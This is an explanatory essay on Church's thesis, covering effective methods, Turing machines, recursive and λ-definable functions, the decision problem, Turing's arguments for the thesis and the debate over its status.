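# Church's thesis and the claim that every task with a specifiable correct output is computable

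## What does Church's thesis say?

Church's thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by an effective method. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person with paper and pencil could follow without insight, and that gives the answer in finitely many steps. A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. The American logician Alonzo Church and the British mathematician Alan Turing arrived at the thesis independently and published in 1936. People often restate it as the broader claim that a computer can produce the correct output of any task for which someone can specify that output. Unlike Church's thesis, this claim also covers tasks for which no effective method exists. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*,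 gave an example of an exactly defined number that no Turing machine can write out.

### Tasks as functions

Logicians describe a task as a function that pairs each possible input with one output, where inputs and outputs are finite strings of symbols. Adding 1 in binary is the function that pairs each binary number with the next one, such as 1011 with 1100. A yes/no question becomes a function whose output is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

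The function is only the pairing. It exists whether or not anyone knows how to get from an input to its output, and Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, gave an example that makes the point well. Take the function that has the value 2 for a number n if there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, and the value 1 if there are none. Church remarked that the problem becomes trivial unless one demands a function that people can effectively calculate. Some function with those values is bound to exist, whatever the facts about the equation turn out to be, and what the mathematician wants is a way of getting the values. (Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s supplied one: the value is 2 for n = 1 and n = 2, and 1 ever after.)

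Much of the early literature deals only with functions of positive whole numbers. This loses no generality, because one can turn any string of symbols into a number and back again. Church did this with a method borrowed from the logician Kurt Gödel. He gave each symbol of his notation a number (11 for an opening bracket, 13 for a closing one, 17 for the letter a, 19 for b) and used those numbers as exponents of the successive primes. The six-symbol formula {a}(b) becomes 2¹¹ · 3¹⁷ · 5¹³ · 7¹¹ · 11¹⁹ · 13¹³, and one can recover the formula by factorising that number.

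### Effective methods

The word "effective" is a term of art here and has little to do with being efficient or successful. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions that a method must meet:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each a finite string of symbols.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error reaches the result after a finite number of steps.
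3. A human being can carry it out, in practice or at least in principle, with no equipment beyond paper and pencil.
4. It calls for no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The standard example is the truth-table test, which checks whether a formula of propositional logic is a tautology, meaning that it is true whether its parts are true or false. Suppose the formula is (A & (A → B)) → B. The arrow means "if … then", and logicians count an arrow formula as false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The person doing the test writes down every combination of true and false for A and B, then fills in the columns from left to right.

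| A | B | A → B | A & (A → B) | (A & (A → B)) → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

Every entry in the last column is "true", so the formula is a tautology. The similar formula (B & (A → B)) → A is not a tautology, because its last column has "false" in the row where A is false and B is true. The person never has to understand what the formulas are about.

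The number of rows doubles with each new letter. A formula with thirty letters needs 1,073,741,824 rows, which would take 34 years to write at one row a second. The method is still effective, because the definition allows any finite amount of time, patience and paper.

### Turing machines

The fourth condition is imprecise because the list leaves open what counts as insight. Turing replaced the informal idea with an exactly described device, which he modeled on a person doing sums. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and Turing began by comparing such a person to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions.

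A Turing machine works on an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the machine's table gives only the symbol to write, whether to move one square left, move one square right or stay put, and the next state. The machine with the following table adds 1 to a binary number, starting on the leftmost digit in the state "seek".

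| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Give it 1011, which is eleven in binary, and it runs for eight steps.

| Step | State | Symbol scanned | What the machine does | Tape afterwards |
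|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | seek | 1, 0, 1, 1 in turn | leaves each digit alone and moves right | 1011 |
| 5 | seek | blank | moves left, changes to carry | 1011 |
| 6 | carry | 1 | writes 0, moves left | 1010 |
| 7 | carry | 1 | writes 0, moves left | 1000 |
| 8 | carry | 0 | writes 1, stops | 1100 |

The result is 1100, or twelve. The same six rules work for binary numbers of any length. On 111, the machine carries past the left end of the number, so it applies the last rule and finishes with 1000.

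A function is computable if a single Turing machine, with a fixed table, gives the right output for every input. If a different machine were allowed for each input, every function would count as computable, because for any one input some machine prints the right output.

Turing designed most of his 1936 machines to run forever, writing out the digits of a real number. He called a number computable if some machine could do this for it. His first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. The numbers π and e are computable in this sense. The digits of a computable number also define a computable function. For π, the function's value for input n is the nth digit after the decimal point, so it is 1 for input 1, 4 for input 2 and 1 for input 3.

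Turing also noticed that a machine's table is a finite string of symbols, so one can code it as a number. His scheme codes the alternating machine as a 47-digit number that starts 31332531. One machine can therefore take the description of another as its input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and then computes the same sequence. More important for logic in 1936, the coding also made questions about machines, such as whether a given one ever prints a 0, into tasks with inputs and outputs like any other.

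### Two other definitions

Church had two exact definitions of his own, neither of which involves a machine. A function is recursive if, from some finite set of equations, exactly one value can be derived for each input by substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals. Addition needs only two equations, x + 1 = S(x) and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(x) is the number after x. Since 2 is S(1), 3 + 2 = 3 + S(1) = S(3 + 1) = S(S(3)) = 5.

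A function is λ-definable (lambda-definable) if a formula in a notation Church invented yields its values by repeated substitution. Stephen Kleene, a former student of Church's, explained the notation in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981) with an example from school algebra. The expression λx[x⁴ + 3x² + 2] names the function rather than any of its values, and applying it to 2 means putting 2 in place of x, which gives 30. In the pure form of the notation, even numbers are formulas of this kind. The number 2 is λfx·f(f(x)), meaning "do f twice". Kleene recalled that before the research nobody had guessed how much the notation could express.

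All three definitions cover the same functions. Church and Kleene proved that the recursive functions and the λ-definable ones coincide. Turing learned of Church's work while preparing his own paper and added an appendix, dated 28 August 1936, outlining a proof that the λ-definable functions are the ones his machines can compute. For a given λ-formula, he described a machine that writes out the formulas obtainable from it by substitution until it reaches the one for the answer. For a given machine, he coded each complete situation (tape, state and scanned square) as a number. The machine's table then determines a function that takes each of these numbers to the next. This function has a very restricted form, though not usually a very simple one, and is λ-definable.

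### The thesis and its converse

Church's thesis is that every function a person can calculate by an effective method is computable. It is also commonly called the Church-Turing thesis, or Turing's thesis when stated in terms of Turing machines.

The converse is that every computable function has an effective method, and this half is easy to show. A Turing machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow with a pencil, as a reader who worked through the eight steps on 1011 has done. Church gave a similar argument for recursive functions. To find a value, a person lists the equations that follow from the defining ones until the equation that gives the value appears. Church admitted in a footnote that a strict reader might want a constructive proof that this equation will appear, and he left the meaning of "constructive" to the reader.

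The thesis itself is the harder half to justify, because it connects an informal notion to an exact one. Turing supported it by analyzing what a human calculator can do in a single step. The claim is also limited to what such a calculator can do. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) stress in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that Church and Turing were writing about computation in its 1936 sense, which was computation by people. The thesis alone implies nothing about a task that has no effective method, however clearly its correct output is defined.

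### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

Logicians call a yes/no question decidable if a single Turing machine answers it correctly, and stops, on every input. For example, it is decidable whether a formula of propositional logic is a tautology, because a machine can fill in the formula's truth table.

A question is semi-decidable if some Turing machine stops exactly on the inputs whose answer is yes. If the machine stops, the answer is yes. If it has run for a year without stopping, the answer may be no, or the machine may just need more time. Church's paper contains one of the earliest examples. Some λ-formulas can be reduced to a final form, where no further substitution is possible, and others cannot. A machine can list all the formulas that have a final form, so the question whether a formula has one is semi-decidable. Church proved that no recursive function gives the correct answer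 for every formula, so the question is not decidable.

In *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers* (1943), Kleene stated, in effect, that a question is decidable if and only if both the question and its opposite are semi-decidable. A decidable question plainly meets this condition. For the converse, suppose one machine stops exactly when the answer is yes and another stops exactly when it is no. We can run them alternately, one step at a time, since the first might never stop if we tried to finish it before starting the second. Every input has one answer or the other (Kleene noted that the proof relies on classical logic here), so one of the machines must eventually stop, and whichever does gives the answer.

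### The decision problem

These notions came out of an attempt to solve a problem that the German mathematician David Hilbert had made famous. In a 1928 logic textbook, Hilbert and his assistant Wilhelm Ackermann called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem is to find an effective method that determines, for any formula of the predicate calculus, whether the rules of the calculus suffice to prove it. The predicate calculus extends propositional logic with "every", "some" and relations such as "x is less than y".

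They expected such a method to exist, and had some reason to. Hilbert and Paul Bernays had found one for propositional logic, and Leopold Löwenheim had done the same in 1915 for the part of the predicate calculus that has properties but no relations. If the method had existed, nobody would have needed a theory of effective methods, because someone could have produced it and let others try it. Proving that no method exists requires knowing something about all possible methods, including those no one has thought of.

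Church proposed defining an "effectively calculable" function of positive integers as a recursive function or, equivalently, a λ-definable one. He presented the proposal to the American Mathematical Society in April 1935 and published it a year later. In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he used this definition to show that the decision problem has no solution.

Turing reached the same result a few months later in a way that is easier to picture. For each machine M, he constructed a formula of the predicate calculus meaning that M prints a 0 at some point, and he proved that the rules yield this formula exactly when M prints a 0. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore also determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0. Turing had already shown that no machine can determine this, using an argument closely related to the better-known one about whether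 a program ever stops. So no machine can decide provability either. Church and Turing both needed the thesis to get from "no machine" to "no effective method".

Provability in the predicate calculus is nevertheless semi-decidable. Turing pointed out that a machine can write out every provable formula in turn, so anyone who waits for a provable formula will eventually see it. He used this to distinguish his result from Gödel's 1931 theorem that certain formal systems contain statements they can neither prove nor refute. If for every formula either it or its negation were provable, the machine would eventually list one of the two, which would solve the decision problem. Hilbert and Ackermann dropped their hopeful sentence from the 1938 edition of the book.

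### A working hypothesis, and a name

A third logician, Emil Post in New York, had read Church's paper and disliked its use of the word "definition". Post (1936), in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, gave an account almost the same as Turing's, which he had written without knowledge of Turing's work. A worker moves along an endless row of boxes, following a fixed list of numbered directions that ends in "stop". The worker can mark a box, erase the mark, check whether the box is marked, and move one box right or left. Post expected this scheme to match Church's recursive functions, and he planned to show that wider and wider schemes all reduce to it.

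Post called the conclusion a "working hypothesis" and thought Church's identification was one too, though he allowed that the evidence had already carried it well beyond that stage. If the programme succeeded, the hypothesis would become something like a natural law. Post wrote in a footnote that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". It would also hide what he took to be the discovery of a limit on people's power to do mathematics by rule.

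Post had been thinking about this longer than anyone else who published on it. De Mol (2013), in *Generating, solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens*, traces a first version of Post's thesis to 1921. It covered processes that generate strings of symbols, and Post came to believe it after months of work with such systems. He saw that people without that experience would have no particular reason to agree, and concluded that the thesis had to be supported by an analysis of all the ways the human mind can set up a finite process. This most probably led to his 1936 model of a worker moving among boxes.

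Kleene stated the claim as "Thesis I" in the 1943 paper and named it "Church's thesis" in 1952. By 1967 he was using "Church-Turing thesis" for the version about Turing machines, though he said he would usually use Church's name alone for both versions. Writers have since applied the name to many other claims, including one that a universal Turing machine could simulate any finite physical system, which Copeland and Shagrir trace to the physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch in 1985.

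## Why think a Turing machine can carry out every effective method?

The best argument for the thesis is in section 9 of Turing (1936). Turing began by admitting that he had not yet tried to show that his machines cover everything people would naturally call computable. He added that any argument for this must rest on intuition, and so would be "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He offered three kinds of argument: a direct appeal to intuition, a proof that his definition agrees with another that readers might find more natural, and examples of large classes of numbers that his machines can write out. He took the real question to be which processes a person can carry out while computing a number. In his main argument, labelled I, he tried to answer it by describing the person at work.

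### What a person does while calculating

Suppose someone adds 47 and 38 on squared paper. They look at the 7 and the 8, write 5 underneath and remember to carry 1. Then they move one column to the left, look at the 4 and the 3, add the carried 1 and write 8. At each moment they see a few symbols, hold something in mind and do one small thing. Turing held that every calculation by rule consists of steps like these, and he set limits on what a person can see, hold in mind and do at each step.

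The person has only a finite number of different symbols. Turing argues that a square is small, so if there were infinitely many symbols, some would differ by so little that nobody could tell them apart. He made this precise in a footnote, where he treated a symbol as the set of points in the square that ink covers and measured the distance between two symbols by how much ink must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. By this measure, any infinite collection of symbols contains some that are as close together as one likes. This limit hardly restricts the person, because a string of symbols can do the job of a new one, as 17 does for a number that has no digit of its own.

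The person can also see only a limited number of squares at once, and Turing called this limit B. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a row of sixteen 9s and a row of fifteen 9s are the same, so a person comparing them has to look several times.

When the person looks somewhere new, the new square lies within a fixed distance, L squares, of one already in view. Turing anticipated the objection that a reader of a mathematics paper seems to jump straight to a numbered theorem on a distant page. He replied that a long enough paper might mention Theorem 157767733443477. The reader would then have to compare two numbers digit by digit, perhaps ticking off the digits in pencil, so the jump is a series of small steps. Even if a person can recognise certain distant squares immediately, the argument still holds as long as one of Turing's machines could find those squares.

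A "state of mind" is whatever the person is holding in their head that affects what they do next, such as "carrying 1". Turing allowed only finitely many of these, for the same reason as with symbols: out of infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. Someone who needs to keep track of more can write it down. (Gödel later rejected this limit, on the ground that the mind keeps developing.)

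Finally, Turing split the work into steps too simple to divide further. In each step, the person either changes one visible symbol or shifts their view from one square to another within the distance L. Their state of mind may also change. The visible symbols and the current state of mind determine what the person does and which state of mind comes next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether these limits describe human senses and minds or belong to the idea of an effective method. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg, whose work the computer scientists Boker and Dershowitz survey in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (2022), relies on both. A step counts as basic only if the person recognises it immediately, and human senses can recognise only so much at once. Someone who could take in a thousand squares at a glance would have a larger B, but the rest of the argument would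 be unchanged. The argument would fail only for a person with no limit.

### A machine that copies the person

Turing then described a machine that does this person's work, with one internal state for each of the person's states of mind. It scans B squares at a time, and in one step it can change a symbol in one of them or shift its view by up to L squares. An ordinary Turing machine scans one square and moves by at most one. Turing remarked only that the two kinds of machine "do not differ very essentially" and left the conversion to the reader, but it is easy to spell out.

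Suppose the person uses the ten digits and a blank, and sees five neighbouring squares at once. The ordinary machine starts on the leftmost of the five. It reads a 7 and enters a state that stands for "the person is in state of mind q, and the first symbol is 7". It moves right, reads a 2, and enters a state that stands for "state of mind q, and the symbols so far are 7 and 2". By the fifth square, its state and the symbol it is scanning together record everything the person saw at once. It then moves to the square that needs changing, writes the new symbol, and moves to wherever the person looks next. (If the person's squares lie apart, the machine can mark them with extra symbols and move from mark to mark.) Reading the five squares takes 1 + 11 + 121 + 1,331 + 14,641 = 16,105 states for every state of mind. That is far more than adding 47 and 38 needs, but the table is still finite, and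 a Turing machine may have any finite table.

A machine's internal states can stand in for a person's states of mind even if the two are very different. Turing once described the machine's states as different arrangements of levers and wheels, and minds seem richer than that, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that works whatever minds are like. Each state of mind gets a table with one row for every possible view, and each row lists what a person in that state does on seeing it. With eleven symbols and five squares, each table has 161,051 rows. There are finitely many states of mind, so someone can write all the tables on the tape before the machine starts, and the machine then looks up each step. This is enough because states of mind affect the calculation only through the person's actions, and the tables contain all of those.

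Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, said that Turing had in effect outlined a proof of the theorem that a Turing machine can do any calculation a person can do within the limits on the list. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to find a fault in the list or in the way Turing moved the calculation from the page to a tape.

### From the page to the tape

Turing dealt with that move in a few lines. He granted that elementary arithmetic sometimes uses both dimensions of the paper, as in the sum above. But he thought that people could always avoid this, and that readers would agree that the second dimension is "no essential of computation".

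Gandy complained in 1988 that Turing had argued the point "much too briefly". It was not totally obvious to him that one can put a two- or three-dimensional calculation on a tape and preserve its "local" character, meaning that each step involves only squares near each other. In 2008 Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich extended the doubt to all the elaborate structures people might use to organise data. They asked how certain it is that a string of symbols can encode all these structures, and that operations on strings can imitate every operation on them.

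We can check the reduction directly for squared paper by writing the rows one after another, with a semicolon after each, so that the sum above starts out as 47;38; on the tape. The 8, which is directly below the 7 on the page, is now three squares away from it, and longer rows would put it further away, so no fixed L covers a move down the page. Gandy is right that nearness gets lost, but the machine can still find the square. It marks the first symbol of the upper row and the first of the lower row, then the second of each, and so on until it reaches the right column. On a page 40 squares wide, getting from the end of one row to the end of the next takes roughly 3,000 moves. If a row needs another column, the machine shifts everything after that row along by one square. One step for the person may become thousands for the machine, but the definition of an effective method puts no limit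 on time. Turing's remark about theorem numbers covers this case, since a distant square is no problem if a machine of his kind can find it.

The same approach works for anything made of finitely many linked parts. The machine numbers the parts, then lists each one with its label and the numbers of the parts it is linked to. This does not fully answer Dershowitz and Gurevich, because nobody can survey every structure that someone might one day calculate with. A better answer is to start from arbitrary structures instead of strings and ask what a single step can do to them. Gurevich and others have done this with axioms, as Boker and Dershowitz describe. The dissertation *Reflections on Mechanism* similarly finds unconvincing aspects in all the classical arguments for the thesis, including Turing's, and argues that generalisations of his work can avoid these weaknesses.

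### The note of instructions

Turing himself removed the appeal to states of mind in what he labelled argument III. A person who is calculating can always break off and forget the work, provided they leave a note explaining how to continue. Turing supposed that the person works in such a "desultory" manner that they never do more than one step at a sitting. Each time, they read the note, carry out one step, write the note for the next sitting and leave. They remember nothing about the work between sittings, so the note and the symbols on the tape together determine how far the calculation has got.

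The note can be so plain that someone can follow it without knowing what they are computing. For the carrying part of the machine that adds 1 to a binary number, it might read: "If the square has a 1, write 0, move one square to the left and leave this same note again. If the square has a 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop."

Turing wrote the whole situation as a single string, the state formula, made up of the symbols on the tape, a separating sign, and then the note. Each state formula determines the next one. He assumed that an axiom in the predicate calculus can express the rule that leads from one to the next. If so, a machine can write out the state formulas in order and so compute the number.

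Unlike argument I, argument III does not assume that the person has a finite number of states of mind, and it allows the notes to get longer as the work goes on. But Turing relied on the claim that a formula of logic can express the rule. He could therefore describe argument III either as a modification of argument I or as a corollary of his argument from logic.

### Calculation as proof

Calculating a value by rule resembles proving a theorem. A person starts from given statements, applies fixed rules, and arrives at a statement such as F(3) = 10. Church and Turing each tried defining an effectively calculable function as one whose values a person can prove, one by one, in a system of logic, and checked whether this definition admitted any new functions.

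Turing's version, argument II, uses the predicate calculus. He supposed that a sequence of 0s and 1s has a consistent description strong enough to prove what each figure is. For the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the description can state that the first figure, figure 0, is 0, that a 1 follows every 0 and that a 0 follows every 1. Together with axioms for counting, these statements are enough to prove that figure 3 is 1.

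He then described a machine that finds the figures by searching through proofs. Each step of a proof involves choosing which rule or axiom to apply, and the machine can break these choices down into choices between 0 and 1. It numbers each proof by putting a 1 in front of its choices and reading the result as a binary number. The choices 0, 1 and 1, for example, give 1011, so this is proof 11. The machine works through the proofs in order. For each figure of the sequence, it writes down two formulas, one stating that the description implies a 1 and one stating that it implies a 0, and compares every formula it proves with both. It eventually proves one of them, prints the corresponding figure and starts on the next.

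So a machine can compute every sequence that has such a description. Conversely, one can describe the workings of any Turing machine in the predicate calculus, so every computable sequence has a description of this kind. The two definitions pick out the same sequences.

Church had argued in a similar way a few months earlier, starting with the idea of an algorithm. For a given input n, he said, an algorithm produces a series of expressions, and a person can calculate each one from n and the expressions before it. The person can also tell when the series has ended and what the function's value is. Church coded the expressions as numbers and represented the algorithm by two functions, G and H. G takes the input and the expressions so far and gives the next expression, or the number 10 to signal that the algorithm has ended. H gives the final value. If G and H are recursive, then so is the function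 that the algorithm calculates.

Church then repeated the argument for proofs in an unspecified symbolic logic. He wrote that a logic can serve its usual purposes only if each of its rules is an effectively calculable operation. He proposed to interpret this as meaning that each rule is recursive. If so, every function whose values one can prove in the logic is recursive too. Gandy later named this the "step-by-step" argument.

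Church's argument has a weak point, which Sieg called its "stumbling block". To show that every effectively calculable function is recursive, Church assumed that each rule of a logic, being effectively calculable, is recursive. This applies the thesis itself to single rules, and Sieg described the reasoning as semi-circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that too harsh, because Church never appealed to the thesis at this step, but agrees that he gave the step too little support. Church defended it in two footnotes. In one, he claimed that without some such interpretation it is "difficult to see" how the notion of an algorithm could have any exact meaning. In the other, he pointed out that the steps are recursive in the systems of logic then known, such as that of *Principia Mathematica*. This settles the matter for those systems, but not for any invented later.

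Church's argument still shows that a calculation made up of recursive steps can only compute a recursive function, however long it is. Any counterexample to the thesis would therefore need a single step that is effective but not recursive. Turing's argument I is about single steps, so it supplies the part that Church left out.

Turing's argument II avoids the problem too, because he picked one logic whose rules a machine can plainly follow. A sceptic can still ask whether every calculation by rule is a proof in that logic. The philosopher Saul Kripke has since argued that it is.

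Logicians at the time noticed the difference. In November 1935 Church wrote to Kleene that Gödel regarded the proposal to define effective calculability by λ-definability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and Gödel seems to have changed his mind only after reading Turing. De Mol attributes the difference to Church's and Turing's starting points. Church had been studying a formal system for its own sake and noticed that it could define every calculable function he and his students tried. Turing started from a person computing a number and looked for a formal system that captured the essentials of that process.

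### The same functions every time

The other evidence is that many people have tried to define the calculable functions exactly, using very different basic operations, and every attempt has led to the same functions. These attempts include Church's and Turing's definitions, Post's normal systems, the algorithms that Andrei Markov published in 1951, and the register machines that John Shepherdson and Howard Sturgis introduced in 1963.

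| Definition | What happens in one step |
|---|---|
| Recursive functions | a person derives one equation from others |
| λ-definable functions | a person substitutes one formula into another |
| Turing machines | the machine reads and writes one square |
| Post's normal systems | a person removes a string from the front of a word and adds another at the end |
| Markov algorithms | a person replaces one piece of a word with another |
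| Register machines | the machine adds or subtracts 1 in one of its number stores |

A rule in one of Post's normal systems might be "if the word starts with 10, remove the 10 and add 011 at the end", which turns 1011 into 11011. Such rules bear little resemblance to λ-notation or to a person doing sums. Yet De Mol reports that Post proved, with what is now called the normal form theorem, that these systems can do whatever his much more complicated ones can. Post concluded that even *Principia Mathematica* reduces to them.

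Gandy called the argument from the agreement among these definitions the argument by confluence. Epstein and Carnielli (1989), in *Turing and Post on Computability*, call the agreement the "Most Amazing Fact". Some of the definitions influenced each other, so they are not all independent evidence. Post's two are especially strong evidence because one came from formal systems and the other from a person at work. In his 1936 paper he also suggested ways of loosening his scheme of boxes, such as allowing several kinds of mark instead of one, or movable pointers that the worker could carry from box to box. These wider schemes reduce to the original.

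Gödel pointed out in 1946 that computability is unusual because it does not depend on the choice of formal system. A stronger system proves more statements, and definability depends on the language in the same way. But all the computable functions already appear in one system, and moving to a stronger one adds none.

Another reason is that nobody has found an effective method that a Turing machine can't carry out. Turing began collecting examples in 1936, with classes of numbers that his machines can write out. He proved that a machine can compute the limit of a computable sequence if it can also compute how many terms are needed for any given precision. For example, π is computable because it is the limit of the sum 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), whose error is always smaller than the next term, so 2,000 terms are enough to get within a thousandth. Turing showed that e is computable in the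 same way. He used related theorems for the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, and for the real zeros of the Bessel functions, which physicists use for problems such as the vibration of a drum.

The condition on precision matters because, as Turing noted, an increasing, bounded, computable sequence need not have a computable limit. There may be no way to work out how close such a sequence has got to its limit. His class of computable numbers therefore includes the numbers people know how to calculate, but not every number a mathematician can describe as a limit.

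In a 1952 survey, Kleene added that the known ways of building new effectively calculable functions out of old ones all have counterparts for Turing machines. For instance, if one machine computes f and another computes g, it is easy to build a third that applies f to the output of g. This is better evidence than a long list of examples, because it means that combining computable functions by any known method will not produce a counterexample. More recently, Gurevich observed that Turing machines can also match the inputs and outputs of algorithms that carry out many synchronized operations at once, and of algorithms that exchange messages with a user as they run.

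### Could all the definitions miss the same thing?

Agreement among the definitions shows only that they are all right or all wrong. The logician Georg Kreisel asked in 1965, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" The people who wrote the definitions had much in common, and anything they all overlooked would be missing from every version. Elliott Mendelson wrote more mildly in 1990 that the equivalent notions could conceivably all define something related to effective calculability but not identical with it.

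Something similar had already happened with the primitive recursive functions. A definition by primitive recursion gives a function's first value and a rule for getting each further value from the one before, using only functions already defined. Multiplication is defined from addition in this way, by x · 1 = x and x · (y + 1) = x · y + x. Szabó (2017), in *Human and Machine Computation*, traces the scheme to Richard Dedekind, who used it in 1888 to define addition, multiplication and exponentiation. Thoralf Skolem developed it further in 1923. Nearly every function that comes up in ordinary arithmetic is primitive recursive, and according to the logician Henk Barendregt, quoted by Boker and Dershowitz, people thought for a time that the primitive recursive functions were all the calculable functions.

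Ackermann published a counterexample in 1928. In a simplified version, operation 1 is addition, operation 2 is multiplication (repeated addition), operation 3 is exponentiation (repeated multiplication), and each later operation repeats the one before it. Let D(n) be the result of applying operation n to n and n. Then D(1) = 1 + 1 = 2, D(2) = 2 · 2 = 4 and D(3) = 3³ = 27. D(4) is 4^(4^(4^4)), and the number of its digits is itself a 154-digit number.

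A person can calculate D by an effective method, unpacking each operation into repetitions of the one below until only additions are left. For n = 4 this would take unimaginably long, but it requires no insight. Each operation on the list is primitive recursive, but each needs one more layer of recursion than the last. Any primitive recursive definition has a fixed number of layers, and D exceeds the function it defines once n is large enough. So D is calculable but not primitive recursive. Szabó notes that mathematicians in Göttingen knew examples of such functions by the mid-1920s.

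The episode made Gödel cautious. In lectures at Princeton in 1934, he suggested that every function a person can compute by a finite procedure might be recursive if one admitted other forms of recursion besides the primitive kind. He added that nobody could prove this because no one had defined "finite computation". In 1965 he told the logician Martin Davis that in 1934 he had not been at all convinced that his wider concept of recursion covered every possible form.

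The primitive recursive functions are a natural and broad class, but they turned out not to include every computable function. This counts against Church's thesis only to the extent that the two cases are similar, and they differ in several ways. The belief that primitive recursion was enough rested mainly on the lack of a counterexample. Unlike the thesis, it was not supported by independent definitions that converged on the same class or by an analysis of how a person calculates. It also lasted only a few years, whereas the thesis has lasted ninety.

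There is also a standard way to construct a calculable function outside a class like the primitive recursive functions, but it does not work on the functions Turing machines can compute. We can list all the primitive recursive definitions of functions of one number in order, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define a new function g by g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can calculate g, and it differs from the nth function on the list at n. If we list the Turing machines in the same way, some of them never stop on some inputs. If the nth machine never stops on n, a person calculating g(n) would wait forever for a result to add 1 to. To repair the definition, we would have to remove the machines that sometimes fail to give an answer, and no Turing machine can pick them out. Turing proved a result of this kind for his own machines, which print digits endlessly unless they get stuck. A person with an effective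 method for picking them out would already have a counterexample to the thesis, so this construction cannot produce the first one. Kleene later recalled that he had tried it on the λ-definable functions when Church proposed the thesis, and that he became a supporter overnight when he saw why it failed.

None of this rules out the discovery of an effective method that no Turing machine can carry out. Dershowitz and Gurevich point out that Aristotelian and Newtonian mechanics both lasted much longer than Church's thesis had when they wrote, and physicists eventually found both inadequate. Gandy thought it possible that "some genius" might one day establish an entirely new sort of calculation. Argument I is stronger evidence against this than the convergence evidence, because it does not depend on how many definitions agree. It also implies that a person would have to be able to carry out the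 new sort of calculation with paper and pencil by following fixed instructions, yet at some point would have to take in an unlimited number of symbols at a glance, tell apart infinitely many different ones, or keep an unlimited amount in mind without writing any of it down. Nobody has yet described a method like that.

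## Is the thesis a definition, a hypothesis or a theorem?

Church published the thesis as a definition, and Post called it a working hypothesis. Kleene thought that nobody could ever prove it, while Gandy thought that Turing had already proved it. All four accepted the thesis but disagreed about whether mathematicians can prove an exact statement about an informal notion such as "effective method".

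Church defined "effectively calculable" to mean "recursive", but he wanted the definition to match a notion that mathematicians already had, and he argued for the match "so far as positive justification can ever be obtained" for such a choice. If he had only been introducing a new technical term, the thesis would be true because he had decided to use the words that way, and there would be nothing to argue about. Murawski (2004), in *Church’s thesis and its epistemological status*, points out that nobody in the literature treats the thesis as a mere choice of terminology.

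The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel called definitions of this kind "rational reconstructions", meaning exact concepts offered in place of vague ones. The new concept has to agree with the old one in every clear case, but it may settle the unclear cases either way. A law that sets the age of adulthood must count a forty-year-old as an adult and a four-year-old as a child, but the legislature can choose the exact age. According to Murawski, the standard view is that the thesis is a rational reconstruction. On this view, a clear case of an effective method that no Turing machine can carry out would refute the thesis, but nobody can prove the thesis, because part of it is a decision about unclear cases.

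Kleene gave the best-known argument that the thesis cannot be proved in 1952. He said that the original notion of effective calculability is vague and intuitive, and that the thesis gives it an exact boundary. We can therefore ask only for evidence that the boundary never leaves out a function people would recognise as calculable. The philosopher Janet Folina agrees that the evidence is convincing and that a proof is impossible. The Hungarian logician László Kalmár went further. He thought that effective calculability had to stay outside exact mathematics, because what it covers keeps changing as mathematics develops.

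Murawski gives a stricter version of the argument. A vague property has borderline cases, so it can't cover exactly the same things as an exact property, which has none. Taken literally, the thesis would then be either false or neither true nor false.

In a 1954 article for general readers, Turing claimed that one can restate every puzzle as a puzzle about substituting strings of symbols. This is a version of his thesis, and he described its status as "something between a theorem and a definition". It is a theorem to the extent that people already know what a puzzle is, and a definition to the extent that it helps to tell them.

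### Proofs about informal notions

Elliott Mendelson replied to Kleene in 1990 that mathematicians already have a proof of the converse, the easy half of the thesis, which says that a person can calculate every recursive function by an effective method. Smith (2007), in *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, sets out the argument. Every recursive function can be built from a few trivial ones: the function that always gives 0, the function that adds 1, and functions that pick out one of their inputs. One can build new functions by feeding the output of one function into another, or by recursion, which is how multiplication comes from addition. One can also search upward from 0 for the smallest number at which a given function has the value 0, provided there always is such a number. A person can plainly calculate the trivial functions, and if they can calculate the functions that go into one of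 these constructions, they can calculate the function that comes out.

This argument is about effective methods, the notion Kleene thought was too vague for proof. Smith adds another example, that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive. Textbooks call this a theorem and prove it, although they don't formally define "calculable". Folina would reserve the word "proof" for deductions in an axiomatic system. Smith doesn't mind giving up the word, because the question is whether an argument for the hard half can be as compelling as these two.

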